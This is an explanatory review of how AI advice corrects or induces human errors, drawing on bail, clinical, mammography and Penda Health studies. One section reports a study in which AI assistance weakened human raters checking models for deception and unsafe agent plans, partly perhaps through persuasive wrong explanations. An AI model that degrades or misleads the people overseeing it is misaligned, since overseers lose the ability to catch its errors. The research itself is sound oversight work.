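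In Dane County, the recommendations changed what the judge decided but didn't significantly change either kind of mistake. According to counts in a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge didn't see it and 76% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendations reduced the share of cases in which the judge released someone against a recommendation of bail from 20.7% to 17.1%, and the share in which the judge required bail against a recommendation of release from 9.4% to 7.4%. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the share of people who had to post bail was 25.2% without the recommendations and 25.6% with them.

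Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the algorithm alone. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so they could only calculate a range for its errors. Even so, the judge alone did better when unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive. It did not show the algorithm doing better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

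The loss ratio weighs two kinds of wrong decision against each other, not AI-induced errors against missed corrections. If the recommendation led to unnecessary bail for one person and spared another from it, the loss would stay the same. The framework also scores each decision only by what the person would do if released on a signature, without accounting for whether bail would have changed their behavior.

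### Should induced errors count for more?

Counting induced errors separately is worthwhile only if they matter more than other errors. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that they can. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, but half of those killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first treatment, which harms no one, and that a method based only on survival rates can't explain why.

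They measure counterfactual harm against a default action, such as no treatment or standard care. They prove that the change in expected benefit to the patient equals the expected gains minus the expected harm, which generalises the accounting identity for accuracy. In the example, the first treatment saves 30% of all patients from death and kills none. The second saves 40% but kills 10% who would have lived, so both have a net gain of 30 percentage points. Someone who counts each death caused by treatment twice would score them 30 and 20, and prefer the first.

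A trial often can't show whether an AI does more good than harm under this kind of weighting. If each induced error counts double, the AI that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 6 points minus the percentage of cases that are induced errors. That percentage is unknown but lies between 0 and 14, so the score could be anywhere from +6 to −8. If the AI had raised accuracy to 95%, induced errors could make up at most 5% of cases. The score would then be at least +10, and the trial would show a net benefit.

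Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. An experiment can measure the average of a counterfactual loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome of each option. An extra penalty for induced errors isn't such a sum, because it applies only when the answer would be right without the AI and is wrong with it. They also show that with only two options, any loss of this additive form ranks the options exactly as some ordinary loss that ignores what might have happened would. With three or more options, a measurable counterfactual loss can lead to different choices. In a bail hearing, for example, it can penalise a judge for detaining someone when supervision or simple release would also have prevented a crime.

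Sawant and Stensrud raise a different objection, that choosing the less harmful option can lead in a circle. They invent an example with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active.

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs, 1/2 recover with side effects |
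| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched to the less harmful option at each step would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up doing more harm than if they had not treated the patients at all.

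The circle arises because this definition counts only whether a patient does better or worse, not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer *interventionist harm*, which assigns each outcome a value and counts a treatment as harmful if it lowers the average value. Trials can measure this average, and it always produces a consistent ranking. But the ranking depends on the values chosen, and while one of their scales ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, another reverses the order.

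The circle doesn't arise when answers are simply right or wrong, because corrections minus induced errors equal the change in accuracy, and accuracy can't rise at every step around a circle. This holds even if induced errors count double, because any switch that passes this stricter test also raises accuracy. The objection has more force when mistakes differ in severity and a hospital compares each new version of an AI with the last one. The hospital can avoid the circle by comparing every version with the same unaided judgments, which gives each version a single score. Koch and Imai also report a companion paper's proof that preferences based on a counterfactual loss are coherent.

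Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual reasoning can reveal harm that ordinary comparisons miss. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl say it can. In their invented example, a treatment lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points overall. By combining trial data with data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, they calculate that it also kills 21% of all men, who would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the harm can be found in the same data without counterfactuals. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would have chosen it and raises the rate by 70 points among those who would have refused it.

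Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree on whether the data show any harm when they use the same information. Their estimates of the amount may still differ. In the trial where accuracy rose from 80% to 86% with AI, neither approach detects harm from the overall figures, although the AI may have spoiled 14% of all answers. Both detect harm among the routine cases, where accuracy fell from 95% to 94%.

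## How do people respond to AI advice, and to its absence?

People reject some good AI advice and accept some bad advice, so a person and an AI adviser together have their own operating point. Their harm rate depends on how the person responds as well as on the threshold the designer sets. The AI from the worked example would spoil 5% of right answers and fix 44% of wrong ones if it overrode people automatically. The table shows the results if it only advises. The last column gives the correction rate that an automatic AI could reach at the same harm rate with a stricter threshold.

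| Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Team's harm rate | Team's correction rate | Automatic AI at that harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 3.5% | 31% | 38% |
| 80% | 40% | 2.0% | 35% | 29% |
| 22% | 58% | 2.9% | 10% | 35% |

In the first row, people can't tell good advice from bad, so when they reject advice they also lose corrections. In the second row, they know things the AI doesn't, so the team performs beyond the AI's own frontier. The third row uses the Kenyan clinicians' acceptance rates.

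The team's harm rate stays below the AI's 5% in every row, but only if people who receive no contrary advice answer as they would have without the AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may accept bad advice because they treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both are based on the same evidence. Researchers call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia. The chest X-ray favors pneumonia by three to one, and the physical examination independently counts against it by four to one. The odds of pneumonia are then 3 to 4, so the doctor concludes that the patient probably doesn't have it. An AI that has processed only the X-ray now reports a 75% chance of pneumonia. This adds nothing, because the doctor has already used the X-ray. But a doctor who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by three again,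 gets 9 to 4, and changes the diagnosis. Of every seven such patients, three have pneumonia and four don't, so changing the diagnosis corrects three errors and induces four.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing the advice.

They prove this for squared error and similar ways of scoring decisions. The first part can't be negative, so people who combined all the evidence perfectly would never do worse on average with advice. If advice makes people's decisions worse overall, the cause is how they use it.

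How much new information the AI brings depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance of illness is 6.5%. If the two work from independent evidence, a second flag raises it to 83%. If the AI instead uses the doctor's evidence and always flags the same patients, the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who ignores the overlap would believe it was 83%.

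### Predicting when advice helps

The same six researchers apply this idea to yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, assume that a person adds up the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds:

total = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence.

The person answers yes if the total is above zero. A trust of 1 means giving the AI's evidence its full weight, as if none of it overlapped with the person's own. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, advice lowers accuracy if the AI's *capability*, a measure of how informative its evidence is, falls below

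(trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust

times the person's capability. This can happen only if the overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. The table applies the model to a person who is right 76% of the time alone and has a trust of 1. The percentages in the last three columns are the AI's own accuracy.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
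| 30% | Never | Below 86% | Above 86% |
| 50% | Never | Below 82% | Above 82% |
| 90% | Below 74% | 74% to 77% | Above 77% |

Improving a weak AI can make its advice more damaging. With a 90% overlap, raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to about 65% lowers the person's accuracy from 76% to 75%, because a stronger signal gives the person more evidence to count twice.

Lower trust protects people from a weak AI. When trust is one half, advice does more harm than good only if the overlap exceeds 75%. But people with low trust also gain less from a strong AI, so the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task.

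Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight that a perfect reasoner would. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. The researchers also simulated a rule that compared each person's stated confidence with GPT-4o's record on that question, which real users wouldn't have. The rule followed GPT-4o about 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone.

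With Llama, the weaker model, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than people's actual choices. People could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, while the rule used only the two numbers. Encouraging people to trust AI more would therefore help with some systems and not others.

The experiment ruled out complete correlation neglect, in which people ignore the overlap entirely, but the overlap was too small to show how well people allow for it. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the level of trust they measured, their formula predicts net damage only when the overlap exceeds about 86%. A stronger test would use a task such as radiology, where a doctor and an AI often examine the same image.

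### When advice ends the search for evidence

People often receive AI advice before they have finished collecting evidence. A risk score, for example, can affect whether a doctor orders tests. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that even accurate advice can make decisions worse if it leads people to stop collecting evidence. In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to treat three kinds of patients.

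| Patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 10% | +3 |
| Mild illness | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |

Without an AI, the doctor runs tests before deciding. The treatment decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average and the tests cost 0.244, for a net value of 0.120. Suppose an AI identifies every severe case and never makes a mistake. The doctor then treats only the severe cases and runs no tests. The decisions are now worth 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before, but the net value is higher because the doctor saves the cost of testing.

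Testing was worthwhile partly because it could reveal a severe case. Once the AI has found the severe cases, the chance of finding a mild one no longer justifies testing, so some patients with mild illness whom the doctor would have treated without the AI go untreated. These are AI-induced errors, although the AI gave no wrong advice.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower the average quality of decisions this way if there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill and healthy, however many actions are available. With more states, making advice more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. Advice can also draw attention to the wrong distinctions. In another example, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. The advice makes the routine category seem more likely, so the person spends less effort telling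 the important ones apart, and the value of the decisions falls by 0.6%.

These are theorems about perfectly rational people who bear the cost of gathering evidence. A doctor who worries more about patients than about the cost of tests might keep testing.

In experiments reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with the AI's advice in 50% of the trials in which they reported using the available evidence and in 64% of the others. Looking at the evidence may have made them more critical, but people who already doubted the advice may also have been more likely to look.

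Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The payment made people more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI. Someone who adopts the AI's wrong answer when they would otherwise have withheld judgment is worse off, even though they had no right answer to lose. The four-cell table has no place for this kind of harm.

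### AI assistance for people who check AI

A person who checks an AI's work is most useful when the AI is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* studied whether AI assistance helps people do this checking better. Its 416 raters made 35,613 judgments about 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. With assistance, the raters' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from about 36% to about 21%, while their overall accuracy barely changed.

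If the assistance caused this fall, the figures give a minimum number of induced errors. The first kind of assistance came from Anthropic's Sonnet and the second from Google's Gemini. The table shows the minimum changes per 1,000 questions, compared with committees of three unaided raters.

| Assistance | Right answers lost where the model was wrong | Right answers gained where the model was right |
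|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 56 | 48 |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 53 | 73 |

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees lost at least 44% of the right answers they would have given without help.

With the first kind of assistance, raters saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short explanation. They didn't know which answer the model preferred. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying and 16% of the time in one about conversations, which is worse than choosing at random. Listing the right answer therefore isn't enough to produce a correction, perhaps because the explanations for the wrong answers were more persuasive.

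The second kind of assistance divided each question into parts and was meant to leave the uncertain ones to the rater. But on questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the parts in advance, and it left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters mostly reviewed the AI's answers instead of supplying missing ones.

Assistance also made raters more accurate about safe plans but less likely to recognize unsafe ones. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of assistance. Someone who cares mainly about catching unsafe plans might therefore prefer unaided raters, even if assistance raised overall accuracy.

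The comparison is only observational. It classifies each question by whether the model got it right when answering alone, but the advice a particular rater saw may have differed from that answer.

Combining people's unaided answers with the model's could help, but only with a good way to choose between them. On 12.7% of all questions, the unaided committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The study tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse, on average, than always using whichever of the two was more accurate. The designers had joint data on the human and AI answers, but their confidence measures didn't reliably show which answer was right.

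### Limiting harm during a conversation

An AI could instead adjust its suggestions to limit how often it undermines a right answer. Noorani and colleagues take their method for single lists of answers and extend it to conversations, in which the person and the AI each give a list and can revise it after every message. Because the person's list can change, it's no longer obvious which of their answers the AI should protect.

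Users therefore choose a rule that defines harm. Under one rule, the AI causes harm if its list omits the right answer while the person's current list contains it. Under another, the omission is harmful only if the person has listed the answer twice in a row, and under a third, it is harmful if the person has ever listed it. A separate rule defines when the AI should supply an answer the person has missed.

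The algorithm uses one threshold for each rule and keeps both fixed while the person and the AI discuss a problem. It then adjusts them as the online version for single lists does, with nearly the same guarantee. Someone must supply the right answer after each problem, which may be slow or impossible in medicine. The targets are now shares of all problems, so if people list the right answer in only half of them, a 5% target lets the AI omit it in 10% of those cases.

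Noorani and colleagues tested the algorithm with 50 people, who each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered pictures. Participants saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI with a noisier version of the picture then listed its own candidate numbers. Participants looked again for half a second, revised their range, received another list and gave a final range. The range always had three numbers, so people couldn't improve their results by making it wider.

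Each participant worked with one of three versions of the algorithm, chosen at random.

| Algorithm | Target for omitting a right answer the person had | Target for failing to supply a missed answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Participants' revisions were clearly associated with what the AI listed. Among participants using algorithm A who began with the right number in their range, 5.1% dropped it when the AI's list included it, compared with 35.3% when the list omitted it. Among those using algorithm B who began without the right number, 35.8% added it when the AI listed it and 6.4% when it didn't.

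These contrasts don't prove that the lists caused the whole difference, because the AI didn't omit the right number at random. It may have omitted it mostly on difficult pictures, where people were also more likely to change a right answer or fail to find one.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of cause. Participants using algorithm B, which has a looser limit on harm than A, gave up right answers more often than those using A. Participants using A, which has a stricter target than C for supplying missed answers, recovered more missed answers than those using C. Only about 17 people used each algorithm, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

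Limiting how often the AI's lists omit the right answer does not limit people's errors to the same rate. Most people kept a right answer that the AI omitted, so even if the full contrast for algorithm A were causal, most omissions would not have made people drop the right answer. But some people also dropped a right answer that the AI had listed. If the AI omitted exactly 5% of the right answers that people started with, the drop rates for omitted and listed answers would imply that people dropped 6.6% of all the right answers they started with. Some people would presumably have changed their minds on a second look at the picture without any AI.

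### Does it help if the AI stays silent?

An obvious remedy for bad advice is *selective prediction*, which means withholding advice when the AI is likely to be wrong. Simulations of it usually assume that people who receive no prediction decide as they would without an AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three or none.

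The clinicians judged the first three patients without an AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while 134 saw a version that withheld the potentially harmful ones. The second group read "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. The table shows the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
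|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but it didn't reduce omitted treatments. For every 100 needed treatments, clinicians omitted 11 more when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that leaving these patients untreated may be more harmful than treating some patients unnecessarily.

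Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm before the test that they understood it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, where the AI showed either its whole prediction or nothing, withholding predictions did reduce the harm from wrong ones.

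Experience with AI may also matter. Omitted treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

The experiment gave selective prediction an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between cases with and without AI. Random assignment guards against these effects only in the comparison between the two groups that used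 the AI.

People may infer something when an AI gives no advice, so a harm cap has to cover those cases too. If the cap counted only the wrong predictions that clinicians saw, the system with withheld predictions would appear almost harmless.

An AI's silence can also change how people treat its later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and then received no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

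| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between self-rated experts (the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest) and non-experts, although the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to silence.

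The AI's occasional silence seems to have kept the experts from losing interest in its advice. When experts had started with a wrong answer, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence, 60.6% with the sometimes-silent AI and 56.7% with the one that always advised. Afterwards, acceptance was 67.2% with the sometimes-silent AI and 41.4% with the other.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgment. Experts who used the sometimes-silent AI reported about 20% less mental effort, but in the researchers' statistical model this difference accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, leaving most of it unexplained. When the sometimes-silent AI gave no advice, the other group's AI recommended a particular good option, even if the expert had already chosen an equally good one. These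 needless suggestions may have made experts less willing to accept its advice, although the researchers found no sign that disagreement with the AI explained the result.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. If silence also makes experts more willing to accept bad advice, it would raise their harm rate along with their correction rate.

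## What have deployed systems gained and lost at their chosen settings?

Anyone who deploys an AI must choose one operating point, usually without knowing the whole frontier. The vendor chose it for breast screening software in Germany, and the clinics that use AI Consult chose it in Kenya. OpenAI chose the default for its code reviewer, but developers can change it.

### An alert that can't remove a detection

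In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each scan, radiologists could use their usual software or a program from the company Vara, which has two AI features. The first tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" before anyone reads them. The second shows an alert on the most suspicious scans, but only after a radiologist judges them unsuspicious.

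The alert can lead to a needless recall, but it can't lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer that he or she has already spotted. The table tracks the alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used Vara's program.

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| AI's score passed the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
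| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts they saw, and only half of the accepted ones led to a recall. Of the 541 women recalled, 337 did not have cancer, or about 1.7 for each cancer found. Radiologists who didn't use the program recalled 5.4 women without cancer for each cancer found, so recalls that began with an alert found cancer much more often than ordinary ones. If none of the 337 would otherwise have been recalled, the alerts' harm rate was about 0.14% among healthy women whom radiologists would have cleared.

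Nobody can calculate the correction rate yet, because it depends on how many cancers went undetected. Some of these will surface over two to three years of follow-up, which should also show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

The count of 204 cancers may overstate the number of corrections. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but an alert responds to one radiologist's judgment, and the second radiologist may have flagged some of the same women. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never will. Finding DCIS that would never have spread exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. If that were true of all 61, the alerts would have led to 398 harmful recalls and 143 useful ones, or 2.8 to 1. The true ratio presumably lies between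 that and the ratio that counts all 204 as useful.

### How far to trust the comparison

To estimate the program's overall effect, Eisemann and colleagues compared these women with the 201,079 whose radiologists didn't use it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the program and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

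The study wasn't randomized, and the radiologists' habits distorted the comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in their list of scans, and some read all the tagged scans in Vara's program and then went back to their usual software for the rest, partly because the consensus conference ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer. The comparison group therefore had a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. The researchers learned of this while they were still collecting data and had to replace their planned analysis. The new analysis adjusts for the tag and for which radiologists read the scan, and gives the most weight to scans that had a similar chance of being read in either program.

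In the raw figures, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 6.0 without it, and they recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with it and 38.4 without it. The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The difference in recalls probably changed direction because radiologists who recall more women also used the program more.

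The evidence that the program found more cancers is stronger than the evidence that its recall rate didn't change. The 204 cancers found after alerts were counted directly and come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the statistical model's adjusted gain of one per 1,000. The claim that the program found more cancers without more recalls depends on that model. DCIS accounts for 0.6 of the adjusted gain of one per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancers alone wasn't statistically significant.

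### What the "normal" tag may have cost

The tag, unlike the alert, can cause a missed cancer, because the radiologist sees it before reading the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans the AI had tagged as normal in the group using the program.

In the comparison group, the AI also scored the scans, but radiologists read them without Vara's program. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI rated normal. At that rate, the radiologists using the program would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Some of this gap may be due to AI-induced errors, in which radiologists trusted the tag and missed a cancer. But the gap could also be due to chance, because the numbers are small, or to selection, because radiologists chose which scans to read with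 the program.

To find those 20 cancers, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans had the tag, or 94 women without cancer for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

### How the vendor chose its thresholds

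For PRAIM, the developers set the thresholds using older German screening data, so that about 60% of scans would be tagged "normal" and 1.5% would trigger an alert. An earlier simulation study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), describes how they weighed the options and reports results for 16 pairs of thresholds, which give a partial map of the frontier. The table shows four of these pairs, for two screening sites whose data the developers hadn't used to build the AI. Only the alert threshold differs among the four.

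| Share of healthy women for whom the AI triggers no alert | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 99% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 97% | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

If six women in 1,000 have cancer, moving from the first AI setting to the second adds about 80 false suspicions for each extra cancer flagged. The next step adds about 125, and the last about 180. These are one radiologist's suspicions, before the consensus conference removes most of them.

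Leibig and colleagues looked for the setting that flagged the most cancers without clearing fewer healthy women than a radiologist does alone. On their tuning data, that setting was 98%. Their rule limits the net number of false alarms but is not a harm cap, because the alerts can add new false alarms as long as the "normal" tag removes at least as many of the radiologist's own about other women.

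The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every tag and every alert. In PRAIM, they rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, so the effective operating point in the clinic was stricter than the one the vendor had set.

### AI Consult and alert fatigue

The first version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians mostly used it for difficult or unclear cases. This design doesn't help clinicians who are confidently wrong, because they see no reason to press the button.

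Penda Health, which runs the clinics, therefore rebuilt the tool to check every visit in the background. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern that the clinician can ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda set the levels for these colours by writing definitions and examples into the language model's instructions, rather than by choosing a numerical threshold (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). It added examples so that missing vital signs would raise a red alert. It relaxed the standard for patients' histories because early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details. Another early version flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda doesn't routinely measure blood pressure in children (OpenAI, *Pioneering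 an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*, 2025).

Penda was trying to avoid *alert fatigue*, where people get so many alerts that they stop paying attention to any of them. A looser threshold produces more good alerts as well as more bad ones, but corrections can still fall if fatigue makes people accept fewer of both.

The colours carry information. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate the notes from a sample of visits, then compared the ratings with the last colour the AI gave, or would have given, in each category.

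| Last colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colour was informative for treatment but useless for tests. Even for treatment, the physicians judged that a third of the visits that ended on green still contained an error, so a clinician who takes green as approval will often be mistaken.

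### Fewer errors on paper, no clear change for patients

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version, which Penda had assigned at random to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. When unaided error rates are this high, an AI has many errors to correct and comparatively few right answers to spoil.

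The results call for caution, partly because staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study and OpenAI funded it. The physicians who rated the visits didn't know which clinicians had the tool, but they judged only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

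Agweyu and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in the randomized trial mentioned earlier. The raw rate of treatment failure was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which indicates lower odds of failure with the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see more failures than others, the raw percentages are misleading.

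The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in treatment failures to a slight increase. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

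The two studies are compatible because most patients in these clinics evidently get better even when their treatment is imperfect. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the first study, but treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in the second. A tool can correct many errors in such a setting and barely change how many patients recover within 14 days.

### Was harm or uptake the limiting factor?

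Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8%, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts considered the clinicians' choice about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

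Clinicians followed 180 of the 918 sound alerts fully, 532 partly and 206 not at all. They followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts fully or partly. Partial compliance with sound alerts may often have been enough, but even if it always was, the 206 they disregarded were about eight times the 25 unsafe alerts they followed. On these figures, low uptake did more harm through missed corrections than a stricter threshold could have prevented by reducing induced errors, unless unsafe advice does far more damage than good advice prevents. The comparison is rough, since advice can be sound without correcting a mistake.

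The 2025 study also suggests that the benefit depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last response in any category was red, meaning the problem probably remained. At first this share was 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also sped up the software and adjusted the alerts during the first month.

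In one case from that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. The alerts didn't always display properly then, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain also died. That patient's clinician was in the group without the tool, where the software recorded red alerts but didn't show them. Penda's reviewers looked only at the 12 incidents that staff had reported, and found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

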